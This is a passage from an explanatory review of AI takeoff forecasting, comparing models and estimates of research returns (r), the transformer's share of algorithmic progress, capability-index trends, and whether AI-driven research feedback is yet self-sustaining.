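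In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They prefer the uplift method, which extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, it reaches 16 after two and a half years, making engineers 17 times as fast. The new methods made the forecasts slightly earlier.

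The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish forecaster, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

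These revisions mostly concern when takeoff starts. The reasons for the April and August changes all relate to coding automation, the model's first stage. Faster coding progress is weaker evidence about m or β, because a company can greatly speed up its engineers before AI chooses experiments better than its best researchers do. METR's November estimate is more directly relevant to overall progress, but it describes a period when people still directed the research.

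### A model with eight parameters

Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand and too dependent on time horizons. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder, and plausible values put the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he presented an alternative with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

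In this model, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, L is human labour and C is compute:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the same staff can put ten times as much labour into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) give the returns to labour and compute. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, with steepness v, and approaches 100% without reaching it.

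Kwa's central forecast is close to what growth at a constant rate would give. At the midpoints of his ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026 and would need about 2 million times as much effective compute to do 99%. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in the second half of 2031. Kwa's simulation, in which compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029, gives a median of mid- to late 2032.

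Kwa's model has stronger diminishing returns than the AI Futures Model. Its β ranges from 0.3 to 1, and the lowest value is about equal to the AI Futures Model's median. This comparison is approximate because the two models measure research effort differently. Higher β and slower automation are the two settings that delay 99% automation most. Even a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034, and Kwa thinks both settings together would be needed to push the date past 2036.

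The smaller model can't produce an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. When AI does most tasks, the human-only share shrinks in proportion to S^(−v), so research effort rises as S^(αv). Software alone could accelerate progress only if αv exceeded β. Kwa's highest values are 0.35 for α and 0.67 for v, which multiply to 0.23, below his lowest β. Every run therefore depends on growth in compute and staff to sustain progress, but most reach between 300 and 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. In this model, near-total automation within a decade is possible despite strong diminishing returns, as long as developers keep adding chips.

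The AI Futures team responded to several of Kwa's criticisms. It said that some parameters matter much more than others, and that it had put the five most influential at the front of its interactive website. Time horizons are used only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the team said it had wanted to use other methods too but ran out of time before the launch. The August revision added two such methods, which addresses much of the complaint that the model depends on a single measure.

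Kwa also thought it arbitrary that the larger model's automation curve levels off at 105% of coding tasks instead of 100%. The exact figure probably is arbitrary, but according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the modellers went above 100% because a curve that levelled off there would always leave people better than AI at some important coding task, which they consider unrealistic.

They also disagree about how far compute can replace labour. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which lets research speed up without limit as compute grows. Lifland told him it was implausible that a fixed staff with infinite compute would make infinite progress. Kwa replied that developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, so a very large speed-up isn't absurd. He added that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models,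 so the choice of formula makes little difference. This last argument holds for the years before full automation, but it is much weaker for a takeoff on fixed chips, in which the ratio could change far more.

The smaller model's biggest simplification is that it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Kwa treats early taste as part of the planning involved in coding and ignores what happens when taste becomes superhuman. He therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and warns that takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient. He has called for experiments to measure AI systems' taste, and thinks such experiments are already possible.

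## Has AI progress come in jumps or in small steps?

The takeoff models described above turn past progress into a steady rate and project it forward. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency could average out to the same rate whether it came from dozens of small improvements or from one new design and a few refinements. AI researchers could probably keep making small improvements, whereas a rate that depends mostly on one design might not continue, because a comparable breakthrough might not happen during a takeoff.

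### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the measured gains in language models. They ran ablations, swapping one modern component of a small model for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. They tested the formula each artificial neuron applies, the method for tracking word order, the normalization that keeps the model's internal numbers in a workable range, and two parts of the training procedure.

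Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. The researchers compared the modern model with an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, which reads text one word at a time. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, such as better training data, raised the total efficiency gain to about 76 times, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

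To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. Part of a model's error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The avoidable part shrank as compute (C) grew:

LSTM: avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.067)

transformer: avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.093)

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the transformer's avoidable error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to get the same 19% cut, so the transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating these trends gives a 77-fold advantage at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. The table shows the extrapolated advantage for 2023.

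| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Doublings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

(These are revised figures. Tadepalli used an earlier version, with a total of 6,930.)

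Gains from better algorithms appear much smaller at small scales. For models trained with 10^16 arithmetic operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period.

The large-scale figures are uncertain because nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a 2023 model. The biggest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Epoch AI objected that the original version extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Even with the lines anchored to the measurements at 10^16 operations, making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still provided most of the gain in all these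 variations. Better tuning could also improve the LSTM, since researchers have spent far less time learning to scale LSTMs than transformers.

### A much smaller estimate for the transformer

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the 22,000-fold estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, but credited the transformer with much less of it. They fitted an equation to the published results of about 230 language models. Their central estimate is that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the total gain, measured in doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. At 10^22 operations, close to the scale in the table, their estimate is 6.6 and the top of their range is 28, far below 352.

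Part of the disagreement comes from the form of Ho and colleagues' equation. It assumes that the transformer cuts avoidable error by the same percentage at every scale and that other algorithms improve steadily from year to year. But training runs also grew from year to year, so if the transformer's advantage increased with scale, the equation would count that increase as later innovation. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could differ or change over time. These fitted the data almost as well, so the published results can't settle the question.

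Gundlach and colleagues say their 77-fold estimate is only slightly above the 60-fold gain they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But the 60-fold figure seems to be one that Ho and colleagues quote from earlier work, a 61-fold gain on a translation test, so the two studies agree less than this comparison suggests.

The experiments isolate the transformer's effect better than the statistical study does, but they cover models of realistic size less well. Neither figure deserves much confidence alone, but the transformer was a very large advance by both.

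### What one jump does to r

If efficiency doubled 12 times while cumulative research effort doubled 8 times, then r = 12/8 = 1.5, and a fully automated loop would accelerate. If 4 of the 12 doublings came from one change of architecture, the other 8 doublings give r = 8/8 = 1.0, which is the threshold for acceleration.

The answer also depends on which years have data. If the smaller improvements arrived evenly, a modeller with data from only the half of the record that includes the new architecture would get (4 + 4)/4 = 2.0, while one with data from only the other half would get 1.0.

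Leaving the jump out makes sense if it can't happen again. The Chinchilla correction is an example, because developers could fix the balance between model size and data only once. Leaving the jump out also makes sense in a short-term forecast. If research effort doubles only two or three times, another such jump probably won't happen, so 1.0 describes the most likely course even if 1.5 is right in the long run.

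But leaving out the jump is a mistake if research advances mainly through rare successes. An oil company's record looks terrible without the few wells that struck oil, and the company had to drill the dry ones to find them. Similarly, suppose half of the researchers in the example spent the whole period looking for new architectures. Their effort also doubled 8 times and produced 4 doublings of efficiency, a return of 0.5. The other half had a return of 1.0 from small improvements. Gains of the two kinds multiply, so their doublings add up and r is 1.5. Leaving out the jump would give an r of 1.0, because it would ignore everything the first half achieved.

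A single event is very weak evidence of how often such events happen. If new architectures arrive at random, one in the record is compatible with an average of 0.05 to 4.7 per period (a 90% range). If each accounts for 4 doublings, r could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 3.4.

The same choice changes real estimates of r. Counting research papers gave an r of 1.89 for language models. Excluding the transformer lowers this to about 1.5 if the transformer accounted for 20% of the doublings, as Ho and colleagues estimate, or to about 0.5 if it accounted for 72%, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

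### Gains that need ever larger training runs

If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, one invention can produce years of smooth measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer.

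This can badly mislead anyone estimating r. Growth of 63% a year is a continuously compounded rate of 0.49. Dividing that by 0.86, Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, gives an r of 0.57, even though the researchers in this example discovered nothing after the first model. All the growth came from larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the developer would keep its existing advantage, but that advantage would stop growing.

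Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the study's earlier figures to estimate the size of this effect. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing. It would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. The slower rate is 0.54 times the faster one, which is close to the adjustment in Forethought's simulation, where r was multiplied by 9/16 for fixed hardware. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, so efficiency would double much more slowly in a period without a comparable invention.

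The dependence on scale may also be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues assume. They assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7-fold with 10^22 operations, and the other at 20-fold with 10^20.

Forethought also gives a reason for optimism about progress on fixed hardware. If the available chips can support large-scale training, an innovation that works only at that scale is useful as soon as someone finds it. A takeoff would begin with far more compute than researchers had in 2017, and some valuable ideas may have looked useless at smaller scales. Larger experiments would also make such ideas easier to notice, since even a badly built transformer clearly beats an LSTM when both are large enough. Forethought concludes that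 dependence on scale could raise or lower a forecast. The case for lowering it is stronger for now because it relies on measured gains rather than ideas that nobody has found.

Improvements in training data may depend less on growing compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a representative public training recipe and a public text collection for each stage from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. With compute fixed at 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency by 57% a year, doubling it about every 18 months.

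This progress came in fairly small steps, a few of them backwards. One large collection of varied text, the Pile, did worse than the older collection it followed, probably because its legal opinions and computer code didn't help on the tests. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI researchers could find many such improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. But most of the collections they studied were selected from the same fixed stock of web pages, which developers can filter only so many times.

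### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines how common jumps are in technology generally by reviewing 37 trends that the research group AI Impacts had investigated. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the longest ship had been growing by a metre a year and a new one was 120 metres longer, that would be a 120-year jump. Ten events clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and Grace counts another five that added between ten and a hundred years.

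AI Impacts (2015) chose these trends mainly from cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the results as a loose upper limit on how often jumps happen in similar technologies. The size of a jump can also depend on what is measured. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* suggests measuring the amount of cotton a person could process in a day or the value processed for a given cost, and an invention could change one of these much more than the other.

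By this standard the transformer was a modest jump. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gain equals two years of progress and a 77-fold gain equals a little over four. The larger gain would equal ten years of progress only if efficiency had previously taken 19 months or more to double. Ho and colleagues did find slower progress before 2017, but they had few models from that period.

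Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a general reason to expect few large jumps on the way to human-level AI. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. AI slightly below human level would already have changed the world a great deal by the time human-level AI arrived.

Progress without jumps can still be extremely fast. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

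His argument works best when a worse version is already useful and many people are trying to improve it, and less well for an idea that does nothing until all its parts are in place. Small tests can also hide the difference between two designs. A small test of the transformer would have shown only a fraction of the advantage it had at larger scale.

### The faster trend since 2024

Efficiency data measure the resources developers need to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI tracks ability itself with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests so that it can still measure progress after models have mastered any one of them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.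 These data run to December 2025. METR's time horizons show a similar but smaller change, with growth about 40% faster from October 2024.

Reasoning models are one possible cause. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129.8, and the reasoning model o1 scored 142.3 a month later. That 12.5-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, lacked this kind of reasoning and scored only 137.2.

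The best score from any company rose more gradually. The table lists every record from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leader in mid-2024, to the end of 2025.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 144.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
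| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

The largest step, from o1-mini to o1, equaled about five months of progress at the new pace. Reasoning therefore looks more like a new method that made a series of further improvements possible than like one sudden jump. In the law of motion, such a method would lower β for a while.

The timing of the speedup only partly matches the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures and that reasoning models seem to be responsible. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online discussion, points out that METR's faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It also notes that several models without built-in reasoning fit the faster trend. The change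 may have been too gradual to have a single starting date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations looks for one breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous.

The index's scores from before 2023 are also highly uncertain, which makes the slow trend used for comparison less reliable. As with IQ, a rise from 130 to 140 on the index needn't be the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes this objection and adds that a shared measurement flaw could explain why the index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster.

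For these reasons, r can't be estimated from the index alone. A modeller would also need to know how much research labour each point is worth and how fast research effort grew over the same period. If effort also grew faster after early 2024, the acceleration might not imply a higher r.

### Why results can leap when ability doesn't

A test score can shoot up while the skill behind it improves steadily. Suppose each task on a test has 30 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and the chance of a mistake at each step halves every year. An AI that gets 16% of steps wrong completes about 0.5% of the tasks. Over the next three years its success rate rises to 8%, then 29%, then 55%. Someone who looked only at the score could mistake this steady improvement for a sudden breakthrough.

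The same thing can happen outside tests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software without human help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release.

That is a jump in results, but the model's ability may not have jumped by a similar amount. Finding a real flaw takes a chain of correct steps, so a moderate improvement could have made automated searches worthwhile for the first time. Those searches could then cover years of existing code containing many undiscovered flaws. The count also depends on how many organisations used AI to search and how quickly they published what they found. If they work through the flaws in existing code, disclosures could fall again while AI keeps improving.

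The same problem arises in takeoff models that use the share of research AI can do. That share could jump as AI becomes reliable enough for long projects, even if there is no sudden change in how fast AI improves.

### Would superhuman researchers change the pattern?

All the evidence so far comes from research by people. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* contrasts Christiano's view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a rapid change in kind around human level, something like a phase transition. AI systems that surpass human researchers might find designs that no person would have thought of, and a record of smooth progress by human researchers can't rule this out.

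Faster progress alone would also bring such discoveries closer together. Between 2012 and 2023, there was one advance on the scale of the transformer. Forethought's central guess is that progress would be eight times faster than normal at the start of full automation. At that pace, 11 years of progress would take about 17 months, so an advance that people make once a decade could happen during the takeoff itself.

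But small improvements would arrive eight times as fast too, so a new design would stand out from other progress no more than the transformer did. Takeoff would be more uneven than the past only if greater ability helped more with inventing designs than with refining them. That may be true if invention depends mostly on insight while refinement depends on many experiments. However, new designs need experiments too, and the most valuable ones may show their full advantage only in large training runs. Christiano's argument also applies to the AI systems doing the research, since slightly less capable ones would come first and might already have made the easier discoveries.

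An Epoch AI essay describes a similar debate about progress on fixed compute. One side argues that if large gains were easy to find without bigger training runs, people should have found more of them by now. The usual reply is that a data centre full of geniuses would succeed where people had failed. The author can't rule this out, but he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying the evidence. He gives about a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

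The reply is a good reason not to treat past progress as an upper limit, but it includes no estimate of how often superhuman researchers would change the paradigm or how much they would gain from it. A modeller who accepts the reply can add a separate probability of a paradigm change. Raising r instead would mean forecasting extra progress from every doubling of research effort, rather than a rare advance that may never come.

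## Why do the estimates differ, and how do they fit recent measurements?

Most published values of r for AI are between 0.5 and 2, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration. Some of this rough agreement is accidental, because modellers measure different outputs, divide them by different inputs and treat compute differently. The table compares five approaches.

| Approach | Output | Input | Compute | Capability gains | Central value (range) | Headline result |
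|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, from Ho and Whitfill's estimates | Training efficiency | Research labour, estimated from publication records | Left out | Assumed proportional to training efficiency | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.9 across three fields) | Pace rises tenfold in about 1.5 years |
| Forethought | Copy-equivalents of an AI researcher | Number of researchers | Two deductions for fixed chips | Double the estimate | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
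| Tadepalli | Efficiency, mainly of running models | Staff at leading AI companies | Experiments left out | Separate return of 3.45 | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | Software efficiency | Research taste times experiment throughput | Throughput constant | Taste rises with effective compute | m/β = 0.79 | Taste alone speeds up progress in 38% of runs |
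| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency, converted to index points | Staff and compute, weighted by spending | Part of research effort | Inferred from reported productivity | about 0.56 | Feedback not yet self-sustaining |

Progress accelerates above 1 in every row, but the symbol r doesn't always mean the same thing elsewhere. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines it as 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. His threshold is also 1, but on his definition Forethought's central parameters give 1.05 instead of 1.2, and those of the AI Futures Model give 0.93 instead of 0.79. (These conversions put λα and m, respectively, in place of λ.)

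### Why 1.2 and 1.07 aren't comparable

Tadepalli lists his 1.07 alongside Forethought's 1.2 and four other estimates. Forethought's figure includes a doubling for greater capability, while his covers only efficiency, so their closeness doesn't mean they support each other.

The estimates use units that differ by about a factor of three. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, while efficiency doubles every nine months at Tadepalli's rate. Forethought also starts from a nine-month doubling time, for computer vision, but multiplies the resulting r by 2.9 to include greater capability and improvements made after the main training run. It then reduces that figure by about 70% to account for fixed chips and worsening returns. These adjustments nearly cancel, which is why 1.2 is close to 1.07.

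The next table applies Forethought's adjustments to other starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | Before adjustment | With capability and post-training gains | After Forethought's deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, used by Forethought | 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Average used by Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Language models, from Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

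After this conversion, Tadepalli's estimate is about a quarter lower than Forethought's and falls below the threshold, while Forethought's is above it. The conversion may slightly overstate his estimate, because half the weight in it comes from the cost of running models, which Forethought's capability multiplier partly includes.

Ord calls the efficiency-based models a "labour explosion", since they describe a growing supply of equally intelligent workers. He considers them something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to become more intelligent. But they are a lower bound only if more labour is enough to sustain acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, more labour isn't enough, because the tasks AI can't do eventually hold back the rest.

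In the AI Futures Model, the ratio m/β corresponds to r and equals 0.79, the product of two quantities. The first, 1/β, is how much software improves when research effort increases, about 3.2 doublings of software per doubling of effort. The second, m, is how much research effort increases when software improves, about 0.25 doublings of effort per doubling of effective compute.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1 and the feedback at about 0.56. The AI Futures Model reduces coding labour to allow for parallel work before counting it as effort, so effort grew more slowly by its measure and the return looks higher. A return is only meaningful with a feedback measured in the same units of effort, so it would be a mistake to combine this higher return with Cunningham and colleagues' stronger feedback to get 1.8.

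### What 60%, 49% and 38% refer to

Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up from full automation, which requires r to be above 1. It also gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of progress happen within one year.

Software progress can accelerate without compressing several years of overall progress into one, and vice versa. If it started at 20 times its recent pace and r stayed at 0.8, it would slow from the first month but still produce three years of overall progress in one. If it started at only twice its recent pace and r stayed at 1.2, it would accelerate but produce little more than one year of overall progress in the first year.

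Tadepalli's 49% is the share of simulated draws in which efficiency and capability returns both exceed 1. A draw can count without reaching any particular amount of progress or meeting a deadline. The AI Futures Model's 38% is the share of runs, with Eli Lifland's settings, in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. Extra chips and faster coding could still produce a fast takeoff in the other 62% of runs.

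The closest comparison uses the AI 2027 scenario as a common standard. A rough calculation by Forethought gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than that scenario's median. The AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance (separate from the 38% for taste) that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than the scenario's median. The estimates probably differ partly because chips keep increasing in the AI Futures Model but not in Forethought's.

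Cunningham and colleagues also cite an August 2025 survey on whether effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave it 8%. Forethought gives a 60% chance to a speedup of about the same size, three years of progress in one, but assumes that full automation has already happened. If full automation by 2029 had a one-in-three chance, Forethought's forecast would imply roughly a 20% chance that automation happens by then and is followed by such a year, so the experts could have agreed with Forethought about r.

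### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 and changes one assumption at a time, with everything else as Forethought left it.

| Assumption | Pessimistic version | r | Optimistic version | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | Doubles every 25 months | 0.4 | Doubles every 4 months | 2.7 |
| Credit to compute | Experiment deduction leaves one third instead of three quarters | 0.5 | No deductions for fixed chips | 2.8 |
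| Weight on capability | Multiplier of 1 | 0.6 | Multiplier of 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Change in r by 2030 | Effective limit is six orders of magnitude away | 0.9 | No decline | 1.7 |

Every range includes 1, so changing any one of the four assumptions can reverse the forecast. The first two assumptions matter most and have similar effects. But the ranges aren't equally well founded. The first range is the 95% confidence interval around the nine-month doubling time for vision, while the others combine published estimates with illustrative choices.

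Efficiency progress also ranks first in Tadepalli's simulation, where it accounts for 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Growth in research staff accounts for 11%, and each of the other four inputs accounts for 2% or less. His model leaves out experiment compute, so his ranking doesn't measure its importance.

It may also understate the difficulty of measuring effort. Tadepalli considers continuously compounded staff growth rates of 0.64 to 1.15 a year at leading companies, but he also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, a continuous rate of 0.21. Dividing his efficiency growth by that rate would give an r of 4.4 instead of 1.07. The company figures overstate the growth of effort if leading companies mostly hired people already doing useful AI research elsewhere, while the sector figure understates it if most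 of those hires had previously contributed little to frontier models. The true growth rate is probably somewhere in between, which still leaves a wide range for r.

Credit to compute is hard to settle because some algorithms may help only when training runs keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple equations, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

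C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first equation, but in the second they stop helping once A reaches T, so capability can't rise above T² without more compute. A company whose training runs always kept growing might never notice which equation applied to it.

They also suggest that history could be misleading because companies with ever more chips had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of small training runs. If their chip supply stopped growing, they could shift their research towards such algorithms, which academic laboratories already study to some extent. This is a plausible reason to deduct less for fixed chips, but there are no data on how well the redirected research would work.

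The papers also disagree about the value of capability even when they use the same source. A 2023 Epoch AI report examined how developers can trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. Cunningham and colleagues infer from it that doubling effective training compute is worth about one to two doublings of AI copies, a range that includes the 1.5 doublings Forethought attributes to greater ability alone. Tadepalli summarises the report as showing that developers can save one order of magnitude of running compute for every one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute, which would make a doubling of training compute worth only half a doubling to one doubling of copies. Neither paper tries to reconcile the two readings.

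### Acceleration without a singularity

In the standard law, the level of software becomes infinite at a finite date if r is constant and above 1. The same is true in Tadepalli's model, so lasting acceleration always ends in a singularity and he can define an explosion as either one. Ord shows that this equivalence depends on the form of the equation.

Suppose software grows by 10% a month and becomes easier to improve as it gets better. In one version, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 1.1. In another, each doubling adds one percentage point. Both growth rates are 11% after one doubling, but they are 26% and 20% after ten, and about 1,170% and 60% after fifty. The first version reaches a singularity, while in the second, growth accelerates forever but software stays finite at every date.

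Researchers can't use historical data to distinguish between these versions, because they differ little over the few doublings observed so far. The case for a temporary acceleration is therefore stronger than the case for anything resembling a singularity. Measuring r above 1 today gives some evidence about the next few doublings, but predictions beyond that depend mostly on the choice of equation.

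Ord also argues that modellers have neglected generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. A singularity requires this time to shrink towards zero. If each new AI system takes a fixed time to build, capabilities can grow extremely fast, but they can't become infinite by a particular date.

At Forethought's central settings, software doubles about every 11 days when full automation begins, eight times as fast as before. Training runs for frontier models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Software would double eight times during a three-month run, so the AI researchers could benefit in time only if developers found ways to avoid full retraining. Developers could make existing models cheaper to run, improve the same model repeatedly after training, or use better algorithms to shorten the next run. Assuming shorter training runs changed Forethought's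 one-year forecasts very little, but nobody knows how short those runs can become. Ord expects growth to stop being faster than exponential when developers can no longer reduce the generation time.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The estimates of r for a takeoff concern a future in which AI does all or nearly all research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI was already improving research enough to sustain acceleration without more people or chips. Their condition has three parts:

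return to research × increase in effort per unit of capability × increase in capability per unit of software progress > 1

They set the first part at 1, because training efficiency and research effort had each grown about threefold a year. To estimate the third, they compared models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) raises the score by about 6.5 points. Progress therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

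Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

The measured effect was smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three parts 0.56.

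The next table shows how other assumptions would change that product.

| Assumption | Strength of feedback (threshold 1) |
|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain over 16 points | 0.56 |
| Twofold gain over the same 16 points | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, with half of it (a doubling) in the last four points | 1.1 for those four points |
| Fourfold gain, with software improving tenfold a year | 1.2 |

The twofold case matches the top of the 1.4 to 2 range that technical workers reported in an early-2026 METR survey. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also measures help with people's work, while research depends on compute as well as labour. Both points suggest that the feedback was weaker than 0.56.

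However, an average since early 2025 can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to grow, and the third case shows that feedback could already exceed 1 while the average remained well below it. They present no data that rule this out.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If software had also improved tenfold a year, the index would have risen by about 25 points a year at a gain of 6.5 points per unit, but Epoch AI measured about 15. Correcting the gain per unit to match that rise lowers the feedback in the tenfold case from 1.2 to about 0.7. At 6.5 points per unit, threefold software progress implies a rise of about 17 points a year, which is much closer to the measurement.

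The conclusion that feedback wasn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, although it rests on a few rough numbers. It doesn't imply that r would stay below 1 after full automation, because feedback is weaker while AI supplies only part of research effort. If the return to research remains 1 and spending reflects each input's contribution, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that at least half of research spending would have to go to running AI researchers before progress could sustain itself. At the pessimistic end of their range for the value of capability, even spending everything on AI researchers wouldn't quite be enough.

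Cheaper AI labour could also accelerate progress. In an extension of their model, Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of running models as a separate field of research. Feedback from this field adds to the feedback from greater capability, so the two together can cross the threshold when neither would alone. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, the weaker of the two returns sets the limit.

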